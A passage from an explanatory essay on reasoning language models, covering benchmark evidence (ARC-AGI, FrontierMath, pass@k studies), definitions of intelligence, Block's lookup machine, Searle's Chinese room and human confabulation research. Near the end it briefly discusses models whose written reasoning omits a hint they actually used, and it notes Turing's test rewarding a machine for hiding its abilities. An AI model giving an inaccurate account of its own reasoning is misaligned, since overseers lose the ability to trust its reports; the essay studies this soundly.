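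The models were almost perfect on problems like those in training. They mostly failed on unfamiliar combinations and lengths, though they still wrote fluent steps. A little extra training on the new kind of problem quickly fixed the failures, which the researchers interpret as widening the range of familiar problems rather than teaching a general skill. In one case, a model that had learned the operations in one order had to apply them in the other. It wrote the steps in the order it knew and still got the right answer, because the order doesn't affect the result.

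This experiment may be weak evidence about large models. A small network trained on only two operations is unlikely to learn a general method for combining any operations in any order. A large model has seen a great many procedures combined in many different ways, and far fewer test problems are unlike all of them. Wei and colleagues found in 2022 that written steps helped large models but not small ones, so conclusions about reasoning don't always carry over from one size to another. Still, the small-network experiment shows that a model can write fluent steps and completely fail to generalise.

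*Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) tested large models on a disguised version of Blocks World, a familiar puzzle. Gemini 3 Pro still performed well when the problem no longer looked like one about blocks. This counts against the idea that the model only recognises the wording of puzzles it has seen, though it could still have learned the underlying method from ordinary versions of the puzzle. The paper also cites the model's orderly reasoning traces as evidence that it works through the blocks one after another. This evidence is weaker, because a trace can describe a procedure that the network doesn't follow.

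### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

A related dispute concerns what RLVR does to a model. It might teach new ways of solving problems, or it might only make the model produce more reliably what it could already produce now and then. To tell these apart, researchers use pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is right. They calculate it in the same way as Zaman and Srivastava calculated the chance that at least one of several traces mentions a clue. Say that a model solves a problem in 5 of 100 samples. One try succeeds 5% of the time, but 50 tries drawn from those samples include a correct one about 97% of the time:

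$$1 - \binom{95}{50} \Big/ \binom{100}{50} \approx 0.97$$

A model that looks hopeless on one attempt may therefore be able to solve the problem.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after RLVR. The trained models were clearly better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when both were given many attempts, often in the hundreds.

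An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a base model solves problem A in 20% of attempts and problem B in 2%, and after training it solves A in 90% of attempts and never solves B. The average success rate with one attempt rises from 11% to 45%. But with 256 attempts, the base model would almost certainly solve both problems, while the trained model would solve only A. Such losses are plausible because under DeepSeek's training method, the model learns nothing from a question when all 16 attempts fail, which would happen 72% of the time with problem B.

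One reply is that a model given many attempts can guess the right answer. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, counted an attempt as correct only if its answer was right and another language model accepted the written steps. By this measure, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME no matter how many attempts each model had. But Yue and colleagues had checked some of the hardest problems by hand and found that the base model usually produced at least one sound solution.

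Another reply is that the training was too short or too narrow. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia (2025) trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles. On some of the tasks, it learned to solve problems that the base model never solved, however many attempts it made. The training seems to have done more than make existing answers likelier, unless those answers were too rare to appear in any practical number of samples.

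In Apple's study, models without thinking matched models with thinking on MATH-500 when both could use the same total number of tokens. The thinking models did better on AIME, and on medium-sized puzzles the models without thinking did not catch up even with extra attempts. This is evidence that long traces help on problems with many dependent steps. It is weaker evidence about the effect of reinforcement learning, because Claude is the same trained network with thinking on or off, and DeepSeek-R1 differs from V3 in other training too.

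RLVR probably both enables models to solve new problems and makes them more reliable on problems they previously solved only rarely. The balance depends on the problems and the length of training. Greater reliability is useful even on its own, because a user who gets one answer is more likely to get a correct one.

### Research mathematics

The evidence from mathematics looks very different from the evidence from puzzles. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems from the institute Epoch AI. When it appeared in July 2025, the best model solved about 5%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*. The problems are unpublished, so simple recall is unlikely, although OpenAI funded the benchmark and has had access to many of the problems.

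Benchmark problems have known answers, so open problems are a stricter test. The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of them, and a public database tracks which remain unsolved. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) ran a Google system on 700 that the database listed as open. It settled 13. For eight of these, it found a solution already in the literature, and only the other five solutions seemed to be new. The researchers suspected that the problems had stayed open because few people had looked at them, and warned that a model might reproduce a published argument without citing it.

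In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, OpenAI says the results without these proofs could contain errors. One of the most striking results, a proof of the Hodge conjecture for a special class of geometric objects, did not go through the standard procedure.

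A Lean check establishes that a proof is valid, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the theorem in the manuscript, and that nobody had proved the theorem before. If a manuscript passes all of these checks, the model can't have copied the proof from its training data, though it may well have combined known techniques, as human mathematicians usually do.

Such results are compatible with failures at the Tower of Hanoi, where one wrong move spoils a solution of 255 moves. In mathematics, a model can abandon a failed approach and start again, and a program such as Lean can discard invalid proofs. A model that finds a valid proof in only 5% of attempts will probably find at least one in 50 attempts.

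## Which definitions of intelligence do reasoning models meet?

A system that proves new theorems but loses track of the moves in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle is intelligent by some definitions and not by others. People who disagree about whether these systems are intelligent often agree on much of what the systems can do, so their definitions of intelligence need to be stated exactly.

### Conversation and success in many environments

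In 1950, Alan Turing proposed a game to replace the question of whether machines can think. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing predicted that in about fifty years, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes.

Language models have now met that standard. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had participants chat for five minutes with a human and a model at the same time. Participants picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was instructed to play a particular kind of young person, and 36% of the time without that instruction. GPT-4.5 is not a reasoning model, so passing the test doesn't require written reasoning.

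The test also rewards a machine for hiding its abilities. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. The machine waits about 30 seconds and answers 105,621, which is 100 too low. Philosophers such as Ned Block and John Searle have also objected that good conversation isn't enough for intelligence.

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a much broader definition in 2007. They define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and measure it by

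$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent, $E$ is the set of all computable environments, and $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the total reward the agent can expect in environment $\mu$, on a scale from 0 to 1. $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million. Failing in a simple environment therefore lowers an agent's score far more than failing in a complicated one.

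Nobody can calculate this score, because no general method finds the shortest program and the sum never ends. It has no pass mark, so it can't show that a reasoning model is or isn't intelligent. It does suggest that writing a trace makes a model more intelligent whenever the trace raises its success across many tasks. The formula doesn't include the electricity the trace uses or the number of training examples the model needed.

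### Efficiency at learning new skills

François Chollet, an AI researcher, objected in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that a developer can buy skill at any one task with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He defined intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency". Leaving out the technical details, his measure is roughly

$$\text{intelligence} \approx \text{average over tasks of}\ \frac{\text{skill reached} \times \text{difficulty of generalising}}{\text{prior knowledge} + \text{experience}}$$

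If two players start with the same knowledge and reach the same level at a new game, one after 10 rounds and the other after 1,000, the first is more intelligent by this definition. A chess program that beats every human can still score badly if it needed a lot of built-in knowledge or practice to reach that level.

Chollet published the definition with a set of puzzles now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. For instance, the first grid in each pair might contain closed outlines, and the second might be the same grid with the outlines filled in yellow. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, getting every cell right. The puzzles need little knowledge beyond basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry.

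Models did poorly at this for years. GPT-4o solved about 5% of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles in 2024, but a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 reached 75.7% that December. By July 2026, Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5%, according to *Claude Opus 5* (2026) by ARC Prize, the foundation co-founded by Chollet that runs the tests. Scores also rose on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set from March 2025. Models began below 5%, Claude Opus 4.5 reached 37.6% late that year, and Opus 5 scored 90.4% in July 2026.

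ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, replaced the grid puzzles with small turn-based games that have no instructions. The player has to discover what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. As The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains, the score for each level depends on the number of actions:

$$\text{level score} = \min\left(1,\ \left(\frac{\text{human actions}}{\text{model's actions}}\right)^2\right)$$

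If a person needs 20 actions and the model needs 40, the model scores 25%. Trying things at random therefore lowers the score sharply, but the model can think for any length of time between actions. This scoring fits Chollet's definition well, because actions are a measure of experience.

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, people with no training had solved all 135 games, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.37%. In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 0.43% for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.6 Sol later scored 7.8% and Opus 5 scored 30.2%.

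Some of that rise may come from practice. *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* (The Decoder) points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public, so it could have trained the model on similar games. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and did worse on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Outsiders can't work out the "experience" in Chollet's formula without the training data.

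### Two scores on the same day

In September 2026, ARC Prize published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, 62.7% and 99.9%. The model ran in a different harness for each score. A harness is the software that shows the model the game, passes on its actions, and controls how much of the earlier conversation it sees on the next turn.

According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and it condenses long conversations to make them fit. ARC Prize ran both at every effort setting (costs are rounded to the nearest $100):

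| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

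In the Standard harness, Astra was like someone playing an unfamiliar game who forgets everything after each move except a short note to themselves. Such a player would spend much of their time reworking things they had already figured out, which would explain why Astra did worse and cost more in that harness. On the runs it solved in both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens in the Provider Adapter.

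Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter even with reasoning effort set to none. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* concludes that the software mattered more than the reasoning setting. That is true of these scores, but Astra may still have relied on written steps. It may have reasoned in its visible replies, as Qwen3.8-27B did on competition mathematics with thinking off. This might also explain why Astra did twice as well in the Standard harness with no reasoning as with low effort. Without a hidden trace to reason in, it may write more in the notes that the harness keeps.

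Either score can be fair, depending on the question. The Standard harness treats every company's model alike, and ARC Prize believes a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The Provider Adapter is closer to how developers use the model and, in one respect, to the human test, since people remember their last move and the thinking behind it.

Some harnesses give a model much more help than this. In a test with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 used a harness that people had built specially for one game. It scored 97.1% on that game and 0% on another. Chollet therefore rules out harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark but accepts general settings that every customer can use, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

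The two scores led to some misleading comparisons. TNW admits that its own coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. The fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on that harness. OpenAI had reported 38.3% for Sol with retained reasoning and condensed conversations, but that score may not be comparable with 7.8%. The title of OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) refers to a threefold rise, while going from 7.8% to 38.3% is nearly fivefold, so the two figures may come from different sets of games.

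### Why ARC Prize does not call it general intelligence

ARC Prize defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. On efficiency, Astra did remarkably well. In the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their lead here. (The median is an easier standard than the one The Decoder described at launch, which was the second-best of ten first-time players.)

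Doing well at the games does not establish the "any skill" part of the definition. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, which is seldom true of work outside a game. ARC Prize had said from the start that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so it did not change its standard when Astra did well. It concluded that Astra is "meaningful progress towards generalization".

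By Chollet's definition, Astra learns at least this kind of game about as efficiently as people do, but the evidence doesn't show much more than that. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) still reported the same two figures at the end of October. Newer models have appeared since, including Claude Fable 5.2, but ARC Prize doesn't seem to have published an ARC-AGI-3 score for it.

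### Cost as evidence

If intelligence is efficiency, a model that needs $1,000 to solve a puzzle is less intelligent than one that needs $1. Most benchmarks treat cost as separate from ability, but ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots scores against cost per task and describes true intelligence as solving problems "efficiently with minimal resources". This goes beyond Chollet's formula, which includes knowledge and experience but not money.

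OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1, at a cost that ARC Prize first estimated at about $20 per puzzle and later at $200. A second run in December 2024 used 172 times as much computing to reach 87.5%, so it would have cost thousands of dollars per puzzle. In 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% at $0.52 per puzzle, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*. That is 22 points higher than o3's first run, at a cost lower by a factor of about 40 or 400, depending on which estimate for o3 is right.

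A low cost can still be misleading. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the winner of a public competition at the end of 2025 solved 24% of a private set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, at $0.20 per puzzle attempted. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 37.6% at $2.20 per attempt (ARC Prize, 2025). The cost per puzzle solved was therefore about $0.83 for the winner and $5.85 for Opus 4.5. But the winning team had built its system for these puzzles, while Opus 4.5 is a general product. Chollet's definition would count the team's work as prior knowledge, which the price leaves out.

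ARC Prize also compares Astra's cost with what it paid people. Its participants received $115 for a 90-minute session of about nine games, or $12.78 per game, plus $5 for each game they completed. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817. The run covered at most 110 games, since it excluded the 25 public demonstrations among the 135, so each game cost at least $171, roughly ten times what people were paid per game.

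Most of a participant's fee pays for time, so ARC Prize makes a second estimate from energy alone. A brain uses about 20 watts, or 30 Wh in 90 minutes and 3.3 Wh per game. At $0.20 per kilowatt-hour, the energy for a game costs less than a tenth of a cent. The $171 figure is about 250,000 times as high, but OpenAI's price also covers chips, buildings, staff and perhaps profit, so the comparison is meaningless.

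Comparing power draw is no better, because a server that draws 7.1 kilowatts, 355 times as much as a brain, answers many people at once. Energy per finished task, which Mytton recommends for agents, is a fairer measure. Oviedo and colleagues estimated that a long answer takes 3.91 Wh, which a brain would use in about 12 minutes. Whether the model or the person is more efficient then depends on how much of the task each completes with that energy.

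Such a comparison also depends on what it includes. The 20 watts leave out the rest of the body, which the brain can't do without, and the brain would use most of that energy even if its owner were asleep. Learning takes energy too. Over 20 years, a brain uses

$$0.02\ \text{kW} \times 175{,}000\ \text{h} = 3{,}500\ \text{kWh}$$

while the Olmo 3 project used about 12.3 million kWh, some 3,500 times as much. On the other hand, a company can run any number of copies of a trained model, and each new person has to start learning from the beginning.

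### A profile of ten abilities

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They took their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by analysing how people's results on many different mental tests go together. Each of the ten abilities is worth 10 points:

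| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The largest gains include those in mathematics and on-the-spot reasoning, where written steps should help most. But GPT-5 got no points on a card-sorting task in which it had to infer a rule from being told "right" or "wrong". Written reasoning also doesn't help a model remember a conversation from one week to the next, and it makes the model slower, which counts against it.

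The total depends heavily on the choice to add the points. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether a system that can't retain anything new should count as generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes replacing the plain average for a similar reason. Multiplying the ten scores and taking the tenth root, for example, would give GPT-5 a total of 0 instead of 57, because one of its scores is zero. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total can mislead and recommend reporting the whole profile of scores.

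According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an advantage of this definition is that nobody can quietly shorten the list of abilities after seeing how a system performs. Its weakness is that it measures breadth across known kinds of task but not success in unfamiliar conditions. ARC-AGI-3, by contrast, tests unfamiliar conditions, but only within one narrow kind of task.

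Nobody seems to have published an official profile for a later model. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) still uses the original scores. Astra's success at games with unstated rules suggests that it would do better than GPT-5 on the card-sorting task. However, its retained reasoning helps it within a single game, which isn't the same as storing long-term memories.

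### Most economically valuable work

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition doesn't require understanding, efficiency or resemblance to human thought. A system that did most jobs better than people could meet it even if it failed every ARC game.

Applying the definition requires deciding whether "most" means most occupations, most hours worked or most wages paid. The charter also doesn't exclude physical work, so an AI that outperformed people at every desk job might still not qualify. Hendrycks and colleagues exclude physical skills from their definition and reserve the name "Replacement AI" for systems that make human labour obsolete. They also note that a product such as the iPhone can earn billions without being intelligent.

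An ARC-AGI-3 score is almost no evidence that a model meets this definition, since nobody pays people to play these games. A closer test would be GDPval, OpenAI's own collection of professional tasks, but according to EconoTimes, OpenAI reported no GDPval result for Astra. Even a high score would show only that the model does good work on tasks someone has already chosen and described, which is not enough to make it "highly autonomous."

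### Disagreements about facts and about definitions

In a February 2026 *Nature* comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, four academics argue that it does (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026). They begin with the Turing test and then cite achievements such as success in mathematics competitions. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes them as saying that "by reasonable standards" we have artificial systems that are generally intelligent. They assume that humans have general intelligence and that it comes in degrees, and they don't require perfection or a mind that works like ours. According to *Does AI Already Have Human Level Intelligence?* (2026), which is a set of notes on the comment, they say critics who keep moving the standard show "a dogmatic commitment to perpetual scepticism".

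A month after the comment appeared, every leading model scored below 1% on games that untrained people could solve. This result is consistent with Chen and colleagues' claim, because their standard allows a generally intelligent being to have surprising gaps. By Chollet's standard, though, the claim was wrong in February. The dispute is about the definition, since both sides could accept all the test results and still disagree.

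Gary Marcus co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, in which GPT-5 scored just over half marks. In September 2026 he disputed that Astra is AGI, according to Expansión's *AGI has arrived*. His disagreement with Chen and colleagues is also largely over the definition, since they can accept that models have poor long-term memory. But others can check the factual part of his position by giving Astra the same ten sets of tests as GPT-5.

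Yann LeCun, who helped to develop modern neural networks, calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, as Alliancy reports in *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026). He has long argued that a machine needs an internal model of the physical world to predict the results of its actions, and that it can't get this model from text alone. His claim is mainly a factual prediction, which future systems could prove wrong. ARC Prize found that Astra turned unfamiliar games into "compact symbolic world models", which is some evidence against his claim, but the games are coloured grids, far simpler than the physical world LeCun has in mind. He also considers human intelligence too specialised to be called "general", a view that Chen and colleagues set aside at the outset.

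Rodriguez Louro and Rodger (2026), in *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point*, reject the comparison between a model and an individual. They consider human intelligence "social, embodied and collective", and no benchmark score could settle whether they are right.

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, questions what a correct answer shows. In *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* (2025), she and her colleagues gave reasoning models puzzles like those in ARC-AGI-1 and had them state the rule they had used. When the grids were presented as text, the best models matched or beat people's accuracy. But more often than people, they stated rules that relied on superficial features of the grids and missed the idea the puzzle was meant to test. The models may not have used the rules they stated, so this is limited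 evidence of how they solved the puzzles. Even if the rule a model followed were known, whether a correct answer from the wrong rule counts as intelligent would depend on the definition of intelligence, not on accuracy scores.

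## Does it matter how the answer is produced?

A correct answer can come from working a problem out, from memory, or from copying someone else. Definitions of intelligence based only on behaviour treat these alike. Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that no such definition can be right. He defended psychologism, the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal processing that produces it. By "intelligent" he meant having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than someone else. Many courses in the philosophy of AI now start from his position, according to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024).

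### A machine that looks up every reply

Block began by strengthening the definition he wanted to refute. Turing's test relies on human judges, who are easy to fool. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a short program that imitated a psychiatrist by reacting to words such as "father", and his secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Block therefore left out the judges and defined conversational intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks.

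He then described a machine that has this capacity. The number of possible conversations short enough to type in an hour is enormous but finite, since English has a finite number of words. A team of programmers picks out all the ones in which the second speaker makes sense, perhaps by imagining what Block's Aunt Bertha would say, and records them on tape. When you type sentence A, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with A, chooses one at random and prints its second sentence, B. When you type C, it finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and prints the fourth sentence of one of them.

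The machine always replies sensibly, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. Block concludes that sensible replies are not enough for intelligence.

Block does not think his objection to the lookup machine applies to every machine people build. If engineers gave a machine the means to learn and solve problems, he argues, its intelligence would be its own, just as a child's is. The lookup machine only repeats answers its programmers worked out. Block compares it to a player named Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Jones appears to play brilliantly, but his games are no evidence that he is good at chess.

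Another objection is that nobody could build the machine. By Block's rough estimate, it would need 10<sup>1500</sup> recorded conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that a definition should cover every possible case, so a machine that is merely conceivable can refute it. A critic could amend the definition to exclude machines that need impossibly large searches, but the definition would then depend on internal processing, as Block argued it should.

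Psychologism doesn't require an intelligent being to think as people do. Block would count Martians as intelligent even if their minds worked very differently from ours. He rules out one kind of processing, the lookup machine's, and admits that he can't say exactly what that machine lacks. He calls the missing quality "richness" and suggests that it may involve applying abstract principles of learning and problem solving.

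### Is a reasoning model a lookup table?

Physical limits don't affect Block's argument, but they do show that no existing model is his machine. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) considers a table with one reply for every 100-word conversation in a vocabulary of 10,000 words. It would need

$$10{,}000^{100} = 10^{400}$$

entries. A model with 70 billion weights of 2 bytes each stores about 10<sup>12</sup> bits. It may have memorised many texts, but it can't have a stored reply for everything a user might type.

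A table also can't give answers beyond its entries. As *Representation in large language models* (2025) points out, a multiplication table that goes up to 12 × 12 doesn't include the answer to 13 × 12. Nye and colleagues' scratchpad models, however, could add longer numbers than any in their training data.

Adding in columns does use a table, but one with only 100 sums of single digits. The procedure carries a result from one lookup to the next, so these sums are enough to add about 10<sup>20</sup> pairs of ten-digit numbers. The written steps of a trace similarly hold intermediate results, which later passes can combine in ways that nobody recorded in advance. This is the best argument that a trace helps to supply what Block's machine lacks.

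Some models also change course when an approach fails. In the geometry problem that Du and colleagues examined, the model found a wrong sign in its working and became much more likely to reach the right answer. Block's machine never has anything to correct, because its programmers did all the thinking before the conversation began. But reasoning models don't always depend on their steps. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) puts errors into traces to test whether the steps constrain what the model writes next, and concludes that this varies with the task's difficulty.

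A trace alone doesn't prove intelligence, because Block's programmers could have recorded a page of working before every reply, complete with a false start and a "wait". Studies that classify the text of traces therefore can't settle the question. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) labelled 277,534 steps from mathematical traces by the kind of thinking they resemble. It uses human thinking only as a template for describing the text, and the same labels would fit steps that a programmer had recorded.

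The most direct evidence comes from inside the network. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced Texas with California in Claude's internal states, Claude named California's capital instead, so it was combining facts rather than retrieving a whole sentence. It also added 36 and 59 by combining two partial results, and it did both without a trace. The processing that Block cares about can evidently happen in the internal states, and the text may only imitate human working. Valmeekam and colleagues' maze models even did better after training on search records from the wrong mazes. These results weaken the trace as evidence of intelligence, but they don't show that the network lacks intelligence.

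Block's chess player is a more serious worry, because language models learn from what people have written. A model that reproduces a published proof is in the same position as Jones. A new proof is better evidence, since there is no grandmaster to copy. *Does AlphaGo actually play Go?* (2019) draws a similar line between two game-playing programs. It applies Block's objection to the chess computer Deep Blue, which relied on rules supplied by human experts, but finds it much less plausible for AlphaGo, which learned for itself. (Even Deep Blue calculated its way through positions that nobody had stored.)

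### Searle's Chinese room

Block's argument leaves open whether a program of the right kind could be intelligent. Searle (1980) argued in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* that no program is enough for understanding, however rich its processing.

Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing. Unknown to him, they contain a story, background information and questions about the story. The story might be about a man who gets a burnt hamburger and storms out without paying, and the question might be whether he ate it. Searle follows a program, written as rules in English, to choose which symbols to hand back, and he identifies the symbols only by their shapes. His answers are as good as a native speaker's. He does everything a computer would do to run the program, yet he understands none of the Chinese. Searle concludes that running a program can't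 by itself produce understanding, because a program has rules for arranging symbols but nothing that gives them meaning.

He answered six replies, which would require very different things of a reasoning model.

According to the systems reply, Searle is only one part of a system, and the whole system, including the rule book and the scratch paper, understands Chinese. A reasoning model's trace is its scratch paper, so on this view any understanding would belong to the network, the software and the trace together. The trace would matter as a working part of the system even if it explained nothing to a reader.

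Searle finds it absurd to say that a person doesn't understand Chinese but that the person and "bits of paper" together could. He imagines memorising the rules and doing all the calculations in his head. The whole system is now inside him, and he still doesn't know that the story is about a hamburger. Moving a reasoning model's written steps into its internal states would be similar, and by Searle's argument it would make no difference to whether the model understands.

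But a system running in Searle's head might understand something that he doesn't, because a system can differ from whatever is running it. For example, a computer can keep working while an older machine it simulates crashes.

The robot reply requires a connection to the world through cameras and limbs. A model that only exchanges text with users lacks this connection, though a model that controls a robot might have it. Searle answers that the camera would only send more symbols into the room.

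In the brain simulator reply, a program reproduces the firing of neurons in a Chinese speaker's brain, which reasoning models don't do. Searle imagines a man reproducing the same pattern with water pipes and valves, and says that neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese. In the combination reply, such a program controls a robot that behaves just like a person. Searle accepts that people would reasonably credit this robot with a mind, but only until they learned that a program accounted for its behaviour.

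The other minds reply sets the weakest requirement for understanding. A model would only have to behave in the right way, because people judge one another's understanding by behaviour. Searle objects that this confuses how we know someone understands with what understanding is. The last reply, known as many mansions, is that engineers may one day build machines with whatever causes understanding in brains. That would take more than a better program, and Searle has no objection to it. He thinks machines can think, since brains are machines.

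According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, Searle argues against functionalism, the theory that mental states are defined by their causes and effects. Hint tests, probes and benchmark scores can't settle that dispute, because they show what a model does and how, while Searle's argument is meant to hold for every program.

A model might also reason without understanding in Searle's sense. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) accepts that models don't "understand" or "know" anything if that requires mental states, but still counts their imitation of human reasoning as reasoning. This is plausible for at least some tasks, such as arithmetic. Unlike a simulated flood, which doesn't make anyone wet, a simulated addition of 36 and 59 has the same result as a real one, 95.

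### People who misreport their own reasons

If a model's account of its reasoning is false, it doesn't follow that the model didn't reason, as research on people shows. Barez and colleagues also compare unfaithful traces with people's mistaken accounts of their own decisions, but they warn readers not to assume that models think like humans.

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a 1931 experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier. People had to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. One solution was to attach a weight to a cord and swing it like a pendulum. Most people couldn't think of this until Maier casually set one of the cords moving. They then typically solved the problem within 45 seconds.

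When Maier asked people how they had got the idea, one said it "just dawned on me", and a psychology professor described picturing monkeys swinging from trees. Even after persistent questioning, fewer than a third mentioned the moving cord. Maier showed some people a useless hint, a weight twirling on a cord, before the real one. All of them said the useless hint had helped and the real one had not.

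These people had still solved the problem, even though their accounts of how they did it were mistaken. They left out or denied an influence, much as a model does when its trace doesn't mention a hint it used.

Nisbett and Wilson found similar errors in everyday choices. They asked 52 shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned the pair's position, and nearly everyone denied that it had made a difference.

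In another study, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. Across eight such tests, the pairs raised the share of students who gave the expected word, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20%. The students almost never gave the word pairs as a reason, and said instead that their mother used Tide or that they liked the box.

Nisbett and Wilson suggest that people often don't observe what caused their behaviour and instead name a cause that seems plausible. They are right when that happens to be the real cause. Anthropic offered a similar explanation for why Claude said it carried the 1 when describing how it added two numbers.

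These studies have limits. If the word pairs raised the share of students who said "Tide" from 10% to 20%, about half of those who said it would have done so anyway, and their stated reasons may have been true. Similarly, some answers in hint tests may change by chance rather than because of the hint. Nisbett and Wilson also concede that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) calls their review selective and argues that participants may have been responding to what they thought the experimenters expected.

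Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to catch individual people giving reasons that couldn't be true. They showed 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked them to explain their choice.

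Participants noticed the swap immediately in only 46 of 354 trials (13%), and in no more than 26% even counting those who said afterwards that they had noticed. The reasons they gave for choosing a face they had rejected were as detailed, emotional and confident as their reasons for real choices. Some mentioned features that only the rejected face had. The researchers call this choice blindness.

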